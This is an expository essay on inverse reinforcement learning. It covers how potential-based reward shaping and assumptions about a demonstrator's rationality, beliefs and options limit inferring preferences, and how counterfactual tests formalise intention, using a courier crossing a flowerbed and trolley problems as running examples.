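It comes from work on making ordinary reinforcement learning faster. A program that earns reward only at the end of a long task learns slowly, so designers add small rewards along the way as hints, a practice called reward shaping. But these hints can encourage the wrong behavior. Suppose a designer gives a robot courier 5 units of reward whenever it steps onto the flowerbed and no penalty for stepping off. If each step takes 2 minutes and so loses 2 units, stepping on and off again earns $5 - 2 - 2 = 1$, and the robot does better by repeating this forever than by delivering the parcel.

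Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which hints are safe. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. The agent collects the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting: the extra rewards have to add up to zero around any loop.

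Over a whole trajectory of $T$ steps almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

By convention the potential of a final state is zero, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This is the same for every trajectory from a given start, so the ranking of those trajectories doesn't change.

This is useful to a designer but a problem for someone trying to infer a person's aims from a reward function. The muddy garden, where the courier flattens the flowers in order to walk over them, shows the problem. Suppose each half of the crossing takes 2 minutes, delivery is worth 10, and he neither likes nor dislikes what happens to the flowers. We then add a potential of 5 for standing on the flattened bed, with no discounting.

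| Step | Original reward | With the potential added |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten the flowers | $-2$ | $-2 + 5 = 3$ |
| Walk over them to the door | $-2 + 10 = 8$ | $8 - 5 = 3$ |
| Whole crossing | $6$ | $6$ |
| Path instead | $10 - 7 = 3$ | $3$ |

In the original column, flattening the flowers is a chore on the way to something worthwhile. In the other column, it brings as much reward as reaching the door, so a reader might take it for one of the courier's ends. Both columns produce the same behaviour. If he flattens the bed and then goes back to the street, he loses the 5 units again, so he gains nothing by flattening it for its own sake. Noise in his choices doesn't distinguish the columns either, because adding a potential changes the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, and the noisily rational model's choice probabilities depend only on the differences between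 those values.

A potential can also remove the reward for the real end. Let each state's potential be the most reward the courier can still expect from there, which is 6 at the gate and 8 on the flattened bed. Flattening the flowers now earns $-2 + 8 - 6 = 0$, and walking from the bed to the door earns $8 - 8 = 0$. Taking the path earns $3 - 6 = -3$. This reward function gives nothing for delivering the parcel and only penalises the courier for leaving the best route, but it produces the same crossing.

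Shaping still differs from a liking for trampled flowers. The potential shifts reward between the steps of a trip without changing the trip's total. A courier with $w = 5$ keeps the 5 units, so he scores the crossing at 11 and would go well out of his way to make it. A reward function with only one weight for deliveries and one for trampled beds can't represent the shaping, since no feature records stepping off the bed, but a reward function with a separate number for every state and action can.

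*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states that potential shaping, the subject of the 1999 result, is the only addition to a reward that preserves the best policies whatever the transition dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new states). A robot that learned the shaped reward would therefore still behave like the courier in a garden with different paths, and the reward would be wrong only as an explanation of why he trod on the flowers.

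### What the general theorems leave open

A learner watching someone in a single known environment faces more ambiguity than reward shaping alone creates, because a reward that fits the observed behavior may still differ from the true one in environments the learner never sees. The amount of additional ambiguity depends on the demonstrator.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work with a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping his choices random, which leads him to take every action with some probability. They assume that the learner knows his policy $\pi$, the environment, the discount factor and the size $\lambda$ of the bonus. Then for any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward,

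$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s'),$$

produces the observed policy and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$, counting everything still to come. $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The terms in $v$ are a shaping reward with potential $-v$.

The result also follows from counting. With 100 street corners and 4 possible turns at each, there are 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities at a corner add up to one, so the driver's behaviour gives only 300 independent numbers, and 100 remain free, one per corner. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, under which the driver values a turn more the likelier he is to take it and doesn't care where it leads.

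Cao and colleagues say that very little can be concluded about the reward if the demonstrator acts without randomness. If he has a single best action in each state, his behavior can be explained by a reward that gives any positive amount for that action and zero for the others. They also show that demonstrations under a second discount rate, or in a sufficiently different environment with the same underlying reward, would usually determine the reward up to a constant.

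#### Deadlines

Kim and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for a demonstrator who acts for a fixed number of steps with the same reward function throughout. They distinguish weak identifiability, which means that the learner can recover the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant for each starting state, from strong identifiability, which means that it can recover the reward of each action in each state up to one constant overall.

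The weak kind holds whenever actions have deterministic outcomes, the starting state is fixed and the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model. The logarithm of the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities then gives the difference between their total rewards. The weak kind can fail when outcomes are random. For example, if an animal's next position is random whatever it does, an animal that prefers a particular corner behaves exactly like one that doesn't care where it is.

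Strong identifiability also depends on the layout. On a chessboard where every move changes the colour of the square, adding 5 to the reward of each black square and subtracting 5 from each white one changes the total reward by the same amount for all paths of the same length from the same start. The change therefore can't be detected from the trajectories. If the piece can also stand still for a turn, the change in total reward can differ between such paths. Kim and colleagues prove that, where every combination of state and action can lead to every other, a weakly identifiable model is strongly identifiable over a long enough horizon exactly when no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. They advise a neuroscientist studying mice in a maze with cheese and traps to make sure the mice can stay put.

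Shaping stops being a problem because of the deadline, not the chessboard. Suppose the courier's shift ends in 2 minutes, which is enough time to flatten the flowers but not to reach the door. Under the original reward, flattening them scores $-2$, so he leaves them alone. With the potential added, flattening them scores 3, so he does it. The shift ends before he loses the 5 units that the potential added. The two columns of the table now predict different behaviour, because an end keeps its value even when there is no time left to use a means.

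This works only if the courier wants the same things throughout the shift. Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments involving chance, provided the reward for the final state is known and the courier's actions can take him to a sufficient variety of places. They also show that the ambiguity returns if the reward may change over time, because the courier could then be rewarded for the milestone in the morning and stop being rewarded for it just before the shift ends.

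Even strong identifiability gives only one reward value for each action in each state. If an action always produces several effects together, we can't tell from that value how much each effect contributes.

#### Chance outcomes and places nobody goes

Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. This exposes an ambiguity that matters for side effects in particular. They prove that the policy of a noisily rational demonstrator with no deadline determines the reward up to potential shaping and what they call $S'$-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same.

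Suppose half of the beds that the courier crosses die afterwards and half recover, and nothing he does affects the odds. His behaviour shows that the damage is worth $-2$ to him on average. One reward that fits is $-4$ when the flowers die and 0 when they recover. Another is $+4$ when they die and $-8$ when they recover, which would describe a man who crosses in the hope of killing them and is very disappointed when they survive. Crossing the bed takes 4 minutes and the path takes 7, so under both rewards crossing scores $-6$ on average and the path scores $-7$.

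If the courier wears heavier boots, nine beds in ten die. The expected damage is now $-3.6$ under the first reward, so he takes the path. Under the other it is $0.9 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 8 = 2.8$, so he crosses. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments. For any expected reward we choose, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the affected actions that value in the new environment. The theorem requires rewards that can depend on outcomes. If a reward depends only on the state and action, value can't be shifted between outcomes, but the reward also can't represent whether the courier minded the flowers dying.

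A courier who maximises his reward exactly may never visit large parts of his environment, which leaves further gaps in what the learner knows about that reward. If he never enters the rose garden next door, the learner can infer only that the roses don't attract him enough to be worth the trip. He might hate trampling them or feel nothing about it. A noisily rational courier eventually enters the garden, so with unlimited data only the rewards of places he cannot reach stay unconstrained.

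These results all assume that the learner has the correct model of the demonstrator, the correct environment and unlimited data. Skalse and Abate examined what happens when the model is slightly wrong. They found that the standard models of behaviour tolerate some errors, but even a mild mistake about the discount factor or where actions lead can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

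## Choosing assumptions about the demonstrator

The bound $w \ge -3$ on the courier's feelings about flowers came from one crossing and the assumption that he always takes the option with the higher reward. Without that assumption there is no bound, because a courier with $w = -5$, who scores the crossing at $-9$ and the path at $-7$, might still cross out of habit or distraction. The log looks the same whether he preferred to cross or made a mistake, so the learner has to assume something about how he chooses.

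### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer without assumptions about the demonstrator. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, any rule that takes a reward function and returns behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's good sense and biases. They assume the learner knows the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up. The learner must still infer $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$, but every possible reward function fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function it is given and always returns $\pi$.

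Here are four accounts of a courier who crosses the bed.

| How he chooses | Reward for crossing | Reward for the path |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher reward | $-6$ | $-7$ |
| Takes the lower reward | $6$ | $7$ |
| Crosses whatever the rewards are | $0$ | $0$ |
| Takes the higher reward | $1$ | $0$ |

The top line is the original courier, with $w = -2$. The line below it reverses all his signs, so that he enjoys wasting time and trampling flowers but always does what he likes least. A robot that competently pursued this reward would dawdle and trample as much as it could. Observing the courier in another garden can reduce the ambiguities that come from a single environment, but it doesn't help here, because the reversed courier behaves like the original in every garden. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever a robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the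 worst loss possible under any behaviour and any reward.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account of the courier has to contain enough information to generate his behaviour. The bottom two accounts in the table contain little more than that, so they are close to the shortest possible. The reversed account needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward function from its negative. These comparisons assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account has the shortest program, but they would have to know the true account first.

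They also conjecture that the sensible account of a real person is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how irrational the person is in each situation. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. A sensible account would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

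This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible account may be very long and still be the shortest available, because human behaviour is complicated however one generates it. Perhaps the shortest program that produces everything a person would do works by computing what somebody with that person's wants and biases would choose. The silly accounts would then have to contain that program too, which would make them slightly longer. Critics also point out that the argument seems to count against using simplicity in physics. One could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists every event, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. The usual answer is that the sensible account also specifies which of a person's choices were errors, and nobody has found a short way to compute that from behaviour, though one may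 exist.

The reversed account is harder to dismiss. A robot has to choose between it and the original account because the robot keeps the reward function and discards the planner. No such choice is needed between two physical theories that differ only by minus signs that cancel out, since they predict the same result for every experiment.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must already share some of these, since people often agree about what others want. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people don't consistently do what they like least, which rules out the reversed courier. That assumption doesn't settle whether the courier has $w = -2$ and chose well or has $w = -5$ and wasn't paying attention.

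Even when a demonstrator chooses sensibly, her reward can be hard to infer. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confident manner, that he has the winning cards. These rewards are exact opposites, and in both cases the call makes sense given what she believes.

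### What the demonstrator foresaw

An effect the courier didn't expect cannot have influenced his decision to cross. Suppose snow covers the garden and he thinks there is a probability $q$ that he will trample flowers. He scores the crossing at $-4 + qw$, so if he always takes the better option, his crossing shows only that $qw \ge -3$.

| Probability he gave to trampling flowers | What his crossing shows |
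|---|---|
| $1$ | $w \ge -3$ |
| $1/4$ | $w \ge -12$ |
| $0$ | Nothing about $w$ |

A courier with $w = -10$ who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of flowers under the snow crosses the bed when it is covered, but walks around it in June. If the learner wrongly assumes that he knew the flowers were there when he crossed, it will underestimate how much he minds trampling them.

Watching him on more snowy mornings doesn't help, because only the product of $q$ and $w$ affects his choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns in the general problem. By their count, beliefs about where each turn leads add 40,000 unknowns for the driver with 100 street corners, whose behaviour supplied only 300 numbers.

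Economists often deal with this by assuming rational expectations, that is, that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The learner can then measure those probabilities and treat the beliefs as known. This seems reasonable for a courier who has walked the route every day for a year, but much less so for one on his first visit. The learner can also fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study that did this for professional tennis players, recovering their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning a game. A server presumably wants to win, so the researchers could fix the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. They also restricted the form that the beliefs could take. For a side effect, the reward is in doubt, so the learner usually has to fix the beliefs instead.

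Beliefs can also depend on wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models an optimist as someone who multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the outcome's value to them and $\omega$ is their degree of optimism, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that half of all crossed beds die, and that a dead bed is worth $-4$ to the courier. With $\omega = 1$, he puts the chance of killing the flowers at about 2%, so he values the expected damage at about $-0.07$ instead of $-2$. A learner that assumes his beliefs are accurate will infer from how often he crosses that a dead bed is worth only about $-0.14$ to him, because his dislike of killing the flowers lowered his estimate of the risk.

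### Which options the demonstrator saw

In another garden, crossing the bed takes 4 minutes and a clean path takes 3, but a hedge hides the entrance to the path. The courier doesn't notice it and crosses the bed. The learner has a map, so it assumes that he turned the path down:

$$-4 + w \ge -3, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w \ge 1.$$

The demonstrator has $w = -2$ and would have been glad to take the path, but it looks as if he spent an extra minute in order to trample flowers.

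*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's version of the noisily rational choice model, the sum in the denominator runs over the options the person considered, which the robot has to guess.

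They tested wrong guesses about a person's options in simulated grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, and the robot inferred the person's reward by assuming they had chosen from a different set. Regret measured how much worse the robot did than it would have done had it known the right set. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so wrong guesses often did no harm, but the averages differed a lot. Mean regret was 0.228 when the robot's set contained everything the person had considered plus a better route. It was 2.059 when each set contained routes missing from the other and only the robot's set contained the best one. In the worst of these cases, the person's choice was the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, when they wanted short routes that avoided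 it.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large assumed set, which makes the worst case less likely. That advice is based on averages over randomly chosen sets, and the hidden path is an exception. There, the learner got the sign of $w$ wrong because its set was larger than the courier's. In a similar test of their own, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that the person had also rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Regret was 0.666. For side effects, the dangerous addition to the assumed set is a cleaner option that the demonstrator never noticed.

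### How noisy the choices are

Suppose that a learner knows the courier has either $w = -1$ or $w = +1$ and thinks the two equally likely. In the original garden, the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ gives these probabilities of crossing:

$$P(\text{cross} \mid w = -1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 0.881, \qquad P(\text{cross} \mid w = +1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.982.$$

One crossing slightly favours the courier who likes trampling, and lowers the probability of dislike from 0.50 to 0.47. But the small differences multiply. After ten crossings out of ten, the probability of dislike is

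$$\frac{0.881^{10}}{0.881^{10} + 0.982^{10}} \approx 0.25,$$

and after fifty out of fifty it is about 0.004. So a courier who dislikes the damage but reliably accepts it to save three minutes looks more and more like one who enjoys it.

The error comes from the assumption about noise. If $\beta$ were 1, a courier with $w = -1$ would take the path on about 12% of mornings, so the absence of detours would be real evidence against dislike. His dislike would also show quickly, since nine crossings and one detour raise its probability to about 0.71, and over a long record a learner with the right $\beta$ would almost certainly identify him. But if he is much more consistent, with $\beta = 5$, he crosses on more than 99.99% of mornings even though he dislikes the damage. A learner that used $\beta = 5$ would still put the probability of dislike at about 0.50 after ten crossings, whereas one that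 assumed $\beta = 1$ would wrongly treat his consistency as evidence that he likes the damage.

Being unsure about the noise reduces the error. A learner that gives equal odds to $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, with $w$ still equally likely to be $-1$ or $+1$, ends up at 0.41 after ten crossings. Another approach avoids probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies which rewards remain possible when several imperfect demonstrators each have a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best behaviour. For a single courier with limit $t$, this gives the bound $w \ge -3 - t$ again, and repeated crossings don't tighten it. The learner avoids a false conclusion about the sign of $w$, but often can't determine the sign.

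A single $\beta$ may also be too crude, because people don't attend equally to everything they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses the same reward weights for all demonstrations, but one set of rationality values for unprompted demonstrations and another for those given after someone has drawn the person's attention to neglected features. Suppose a courier with $w = -2$ forgets about the flowers when he hurries, and crosses 95% of the time. After a reminder he crosses 73% of the time. If the learner pools equal numbers of mornings with and without a reminder, the overall crossing rate is 84%, and the learner infers a weight of about $-1.3$.

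Many human errors are systematic. A short-sighted courier who ignores anything that happens after he leaves the garden will cross, and regret the dead flowers the next day. Chan and colleagues simulated such biases in small artificial environments and in a driving task. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so the robot's inferences couldn't have been checked against it. When the robot treated a systematically biased person's errors as random, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting beliefs.

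Their other, more encouraging main result is that a biased person can reveal more than a fully rational one if the robot models the bias correctly. In the driving task, simulated drivers with four different reward functions had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so the robot learned almost nothing about which reward they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if they cared enough about speed, which let the robot remove about half of its uncertainty. Knowing the type of bias often helped even without knowing its exact strength. This partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, since a rough assumption about the planner can be enough to make progress, although that assumption still had to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

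No assumption of this kind will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any standard model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that it will never be realistic to expect a model free of error. In the courier's case, repetition makes the error worse.

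### What people usually want

Few people enjoy trampling flowers, so a learner might start with a probability of 0.95, instead of 0.50, that the courier dislikes it. If he is consistent and the learner knows it, the probability is still about 0.95 after ten crossings, so it comes almost entirely from the prior. If the learner still wrongly assumes $\beta = 1$, the prior only delays the resulting error. The probability falls to 0.86 after ten crossings and to about 0.08 after fifty.

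Less obvious assumptions about what the demonstrator wants can matter as much. In the garden where the only way in crosses the flower bed, the courier chose between delivering a parcel and staying at home, and the calculation gave staying at home a score of 0. Rawat and Rust call such an option an anchor, and warn that a wrong anchor can fit behaviour perfectly and still produce the wrong rewards. Suppose the courier sets out on 88% of mornings, which puts the trip 2 units above staying at home, and the learner knows that a delivery is worth 8 to him. If staying at home is worth 0, then $8 + w - 4 = 2$ and $w = -2$. If he enjoys a morning at home and it is worth 3, then $8 + w - 4 - 3 = 2$ and $w = +1$. The sign of $w$, which represents his feelings about the flowers, therefore depends on how much he likes staying at home.

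People make judgments like these about each other all the time. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues tried to reproduce them in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015). They asked 100 people online about a man called Hank who switches a runaway trolley from one track to another. There were 11 track layouts, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. After each story, participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it "in order to" kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also judged whether he thought all lives should count equally or only those of loved ones.

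The researchers model an observer who starts with beliefs about what people like Hank want, works out what someone with each set of wants would do, and keeps the sets that match what Hank did. The model counts an outcome as intended if Hank would have chosen differently without it. The observer initially assumes a 10% chance that Hank wants to kill as many people as possible and, if he doesn't, a 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. With priors this low, throwing the switch to save five people hardly suggests malice, even though one person dies as a result, because almost anyone would do it. Killing five to save one is much more suspicious, because few people with ordinary wants would make that choice.

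Participants' answers followed this pattern. In all 11 layouts, they were more likely to say that Hank had acted to save the people on the main track than that he had acted to kill those on the side track. They were most likely to say that he meant to kill when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when his brother was on the side track. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at $R = 0.97$, and those of a version with three adjustable parameters instead of five correlated at 0.95.

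That is a very good fit to what people say about intentions, but Hank is a character in a story, so there was no true intention for anyone to get right. If participants shared a prejudice about people who kill their brothers, the model would fit better by reproducing it. The 5% and 10% make the model match the participants, but the study did not check them against how often real people want such deaths. An engineer could reasonably borrow the general idea that few people want to cause serious harm, but would need other evidence for the particular figures.

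From an early age, people also judge how much someone wants a thing by what they give up for it. Shari Liu and colleagues reported in 2017 that ten-month-old infants who had watched an animated character reach two goals equally often, but work harder for one, expected it to prefer that one. This held whether the character had to clear a higher barrier, jump a wider gap or climb a steeper slope. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argued in 2016 that such judgments belong to a "naive utility calculus", in which people assume that others choose the actions whose rewards most exceed the effort and other sacrifices involved.

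The courier's bounds rest on the same reasoning. If he accepts losing 4 minutes and trampling a bed to make a delivery, the delivery must be worth at least that much to him. But this inference requires knowing which effect is the goal and which is the drawback. The infants presumably took the climbing as a drawback, so a character that loved climbing would have misled them. If a vandal gave up 4 minutes to ruin the bed, the same reasoning would show how much he values the damage.

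### When disapproval affects the answer

Asking people to label which effects a demonstrator brought about intentionally may not avoid these assumptions, because their labels can depend on whether an effect is good or bad. The philosopher Joshua Knobe tested labels of this kind in 2003 with 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some heard a story in which a company chairman learns that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In this group, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. The other participants heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he had helped it intentionally.

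This is the side-effect effect. *Many Labs 2*, a 2018 project by Richard Klein and colleagues, replicated it with several thousand participants from many countries, and the difference was at least as large as in the original study.

In both stories the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment, which in IRL means he gives it a weight of zero. A learner that treated the labels as evidence of what he wanted would conclude that he valued the harm and was indifferent to the help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about acting "in order to" produce an effect, which is closer to asking about aims. But the layouts where participants most often saw an intention to kill were largely those where they thought the switch least permissible, so disapproval may have influenced those answers too.

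The labels may still contain some information about the agent. *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) reports that 660 participants across three experiments judged harms to be more intentional when the agent had no good reason for causing them. If someone did harm to ransom his daughter from kidnappers, participants thought he had intended the harm weakly at most. If someone had a choice and knowingly did harm for no good reason, they concluded that he must have wanted it.

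That reasoning is partly sound. The courier can't have disliked the damage more than he valued what he gained by crossing, so the less he gained, the less he can have minded. But even a courier who crosses to save ten seconds may slightly dislike the damage, and participants who say he wanted the flowers dead are inferring more than his behaviour supports.

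## Applying counterfactual tests of intention

People's judgments of whether someone acted "intentionally" depend partly on whether they approve of what he did. A counterfactual test of intention is instead based on whether the agent would have chosen differently if a given effect had been absent, or if it would have happened anyway. Philosophers first used these tests informally, and researchers have since turned them into definitions that a computer can apply.

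### Two informal questions

One way to test whether an agent intended an effect is to ask whether he would still have acted if he had expected it not to occur. If Bennett's two bomber pilots had expected their raids to kill nobody, the tactical bomber would still have flown, because he would still have destroyed the factory, but the terror bomber would have had no reason to take off. On the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's test, an agent intends an effect if its absence would make the action a failure, at least in part. If every civilian survives, only the terror bomber has failed.

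Both questions have clear answers for the courier with $w = -2$. If the bed had been bare earth, crossing would have scored $-4$ instead of $-6$, and he would still have crossed. If the flowers sprang up again behind him, he would be pleased, and his errand would still have succeeded. But if crossing had taken 7 minutes, as long as the path, it would have scored $-9$ and he would have taken the path. So he intended to save time but did not intend to trample the flowers.

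The questions identify intended means as well as intended ends. In the muddy garden, the courier walks on a mat of flattened stems. Without the mat, crossing would have taken 9 minutes, so he would have used the path. He therefore intends to crush the stems, even though he dislikes doing it.

Imagining an effect away takes some care. Most raids that kill nobody miss their targets, and a tactical bomber who expected to miss would have stayed at base too. Whoever applies the test has to remove the deaths while keeping everything the deaths don't cause, which requires a causal model of the raid.

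Even then, asking whether someone would have acted without the effect gives the wrong answer when they have two reasons and either would have been enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a man called Louis who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. He wants both dead, and each death is worth 50 units to him. If the bomb could not have affected Rufus, Louis would still have planted it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore imply that he intended neither.

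Duff's question does better here, since Louis would presumably count the bombing as a partial failure if one of them survived. But it is hard to apply to milder wishes. A courier who likes trampling flowers would be a little disappointed to see them recover. Whether he would also have failed depends on whether trampling them was part of what he set out to do, which is what we wanted to learn from the test.

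### Taking the effect away

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues turned the question about absence into a precise test for the model behind their trolley experiment. They represent a decision as an influence diagram, in which rectangles are decisions, circles are states of the world, diamonds are sources of utility, and arrows run from causes to effects. The test has three steps.

1. Find the policy with the highest expected utility, and fill in what the agent can foresee happening under it.
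2. Delete a set of nodes from the diagram and find the best policy again.
3. If the best policy has changed, and deleting only some of those nodes would not have changed it, the agent intended the outcomes in the deleted nodes.

The test gives the right answer for Louis because its second step deletes sets of nodes. Deleting either death alone leaves his plan unchanged, but deleting both changes it, so he intended both.

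In the side-track case, the agent can switch the trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one man. Saving the five counts as $+5$ and killing the man as $-1$. If we delete the nodes for hitting the man, his death, and the $-1$, the agent still throws the switch. If we delete the nodes for the five, throwing the switch would produce only the $-1$, so the agent doesn't throw it. The agent therefore intends to save the five, while hitting and killing the man are side effects.

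In the loop-track case, the side track curves back to the main line, and the trolley would kill the five if the man's body did not stop it. The same people live and die as in the side-track case, but an arrow now runs from hitting the man to saving the five. If we delete the hitting, nothing stops the trolley and the agent has no reason to throw the switch. If we delete only the man's death, the agent still throws it. So the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. This difference in intention may explain why people tend to judge throwing the switch less permissible on the loop track than on the side track.

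The test can also cover a plan with several steps. In a third layout, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. An agent who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards the five. The best policy is to throw both switches, so the model predicts that the agent intends to throw the second one too and save everybody.

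The answer on the loop track raises the problem of closeness again, because it seems strange to intend that a trolley hit a man without intending his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether the agent intends the death depends on the model's variables. If the model has separate variables for the hitting and the death, the agent intends only the hitting. If it has a single variable for the death, then the death stops the trolley, and the agent intends it. They think the single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. An engineer faces the same choice when deciding whether to record "beds trampled" as one variable or "beds crushed" and "beds killed" as two.

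It is also unclear what deleting a node means. Once the hitting is removed from the diagram, something still has to determine whether the trolley stops. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, suggests forbidding the node to take the value the agent foresaw, then working back through the diagram one node at a time. But testing nodes one at a time brings back the problem with Louis. As Ashton points out, the test then implies that someone who blows up his own plane to collect on two insurance policies, and would have done it for either, intends neither payout.

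### Giving the effect to another option

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own definition turns the question round. It leaves the chosen action alone and supposes that the same effect would have come about under some alternative. If the alternative would then have been at least as good, the agent was acting for the sake of that effect. Formally, an agent who does $a$ intends to affect the variables in a set $O$ if

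$$EU(a) \;\le\; \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU\big(a' \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it}\big)$$

and no smaller part of $O$ would be enough. $EU$ is expected utility, and $REF(a)$ is a reference set of alternatives with which to compare $a$. For Louis, planting the bomb scores 100 if he is not caught. Doing nothing would score 50 if Rufus were going to die anyway, and 100 if both were, so he intends to affect both.

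The reference set matters because an agent can have different reasons for choosing an action over different alternatives. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 units to the courier and $w = -1$. Crossing the bed scores $10 - 4 - 1 = 5$, taking the path scores 3, and staying at home scores 0. He chooses crossing over the path to save time, and over staying at home to get the parcel delivered, since he would stay at home if the parcel were going to arrive without him. Someone who asks "Why did you cross?" could want either reason.

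Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that comparing an action with every alternative can give bad answers about what an agent intends. In one example, a philanthropist assigns one unit of value to each school or clinic he supports and subtracts one unit for running a programme. He chooses a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics over one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. If the 5 schools were going to get their money anyway, he would switch to the second programme, so on this comparison he intends to help only schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to help both. They therefore let the modeller choose which alternatives to compare the action with, and suggest including a natural default, such as doing nothing or whatever other people would expect the agent to do.

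The choice of reference set also affects whether a means counts as intended. In the muddy garden, the courier with $w = -2$ scores $-6$ for crossing. If the flowers were going to be flat anyway, the path would score $-7 - 2 = -9$, because flat flowers don't help someone who walks round them. With only the path in the reference set, he therefore does not count as intending to crush the flowers. We can add the option of wading between the plants, which takes 9 minutes and harms none of them. If the flowers were going to be flat anyway, he could walk over them on that route in 4 minutes and score $-6$, the same as for crossing, so he now counts as intending to crush them. Deleting the effect gave this answer without a third option.

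Requiring the smallest possible set causes another difficulty. Consider a student for whom studying for an exam reduces utility by 1, good grades add 10, and the job they lead to adds another 10. She would have no reason to study if good grades were guaranteed, since the job would follow, but she would still study for the grades if only the job were guaranteed. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, which implies, absurdly, that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, which separates the grades as a means from the satisfaction as an end. A modeller who didn't already know the right answer might not think to add this variable.

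### Which outcome the agent was after

A surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing that the operation may kill him. She operates in order to affect whether he lives, but identifying that variable doesn't show which result she wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends the best outcome the action might produce. They admit that this can sound odd when chance is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize of $5,000,000, but we would hardly say that she intends to win it.

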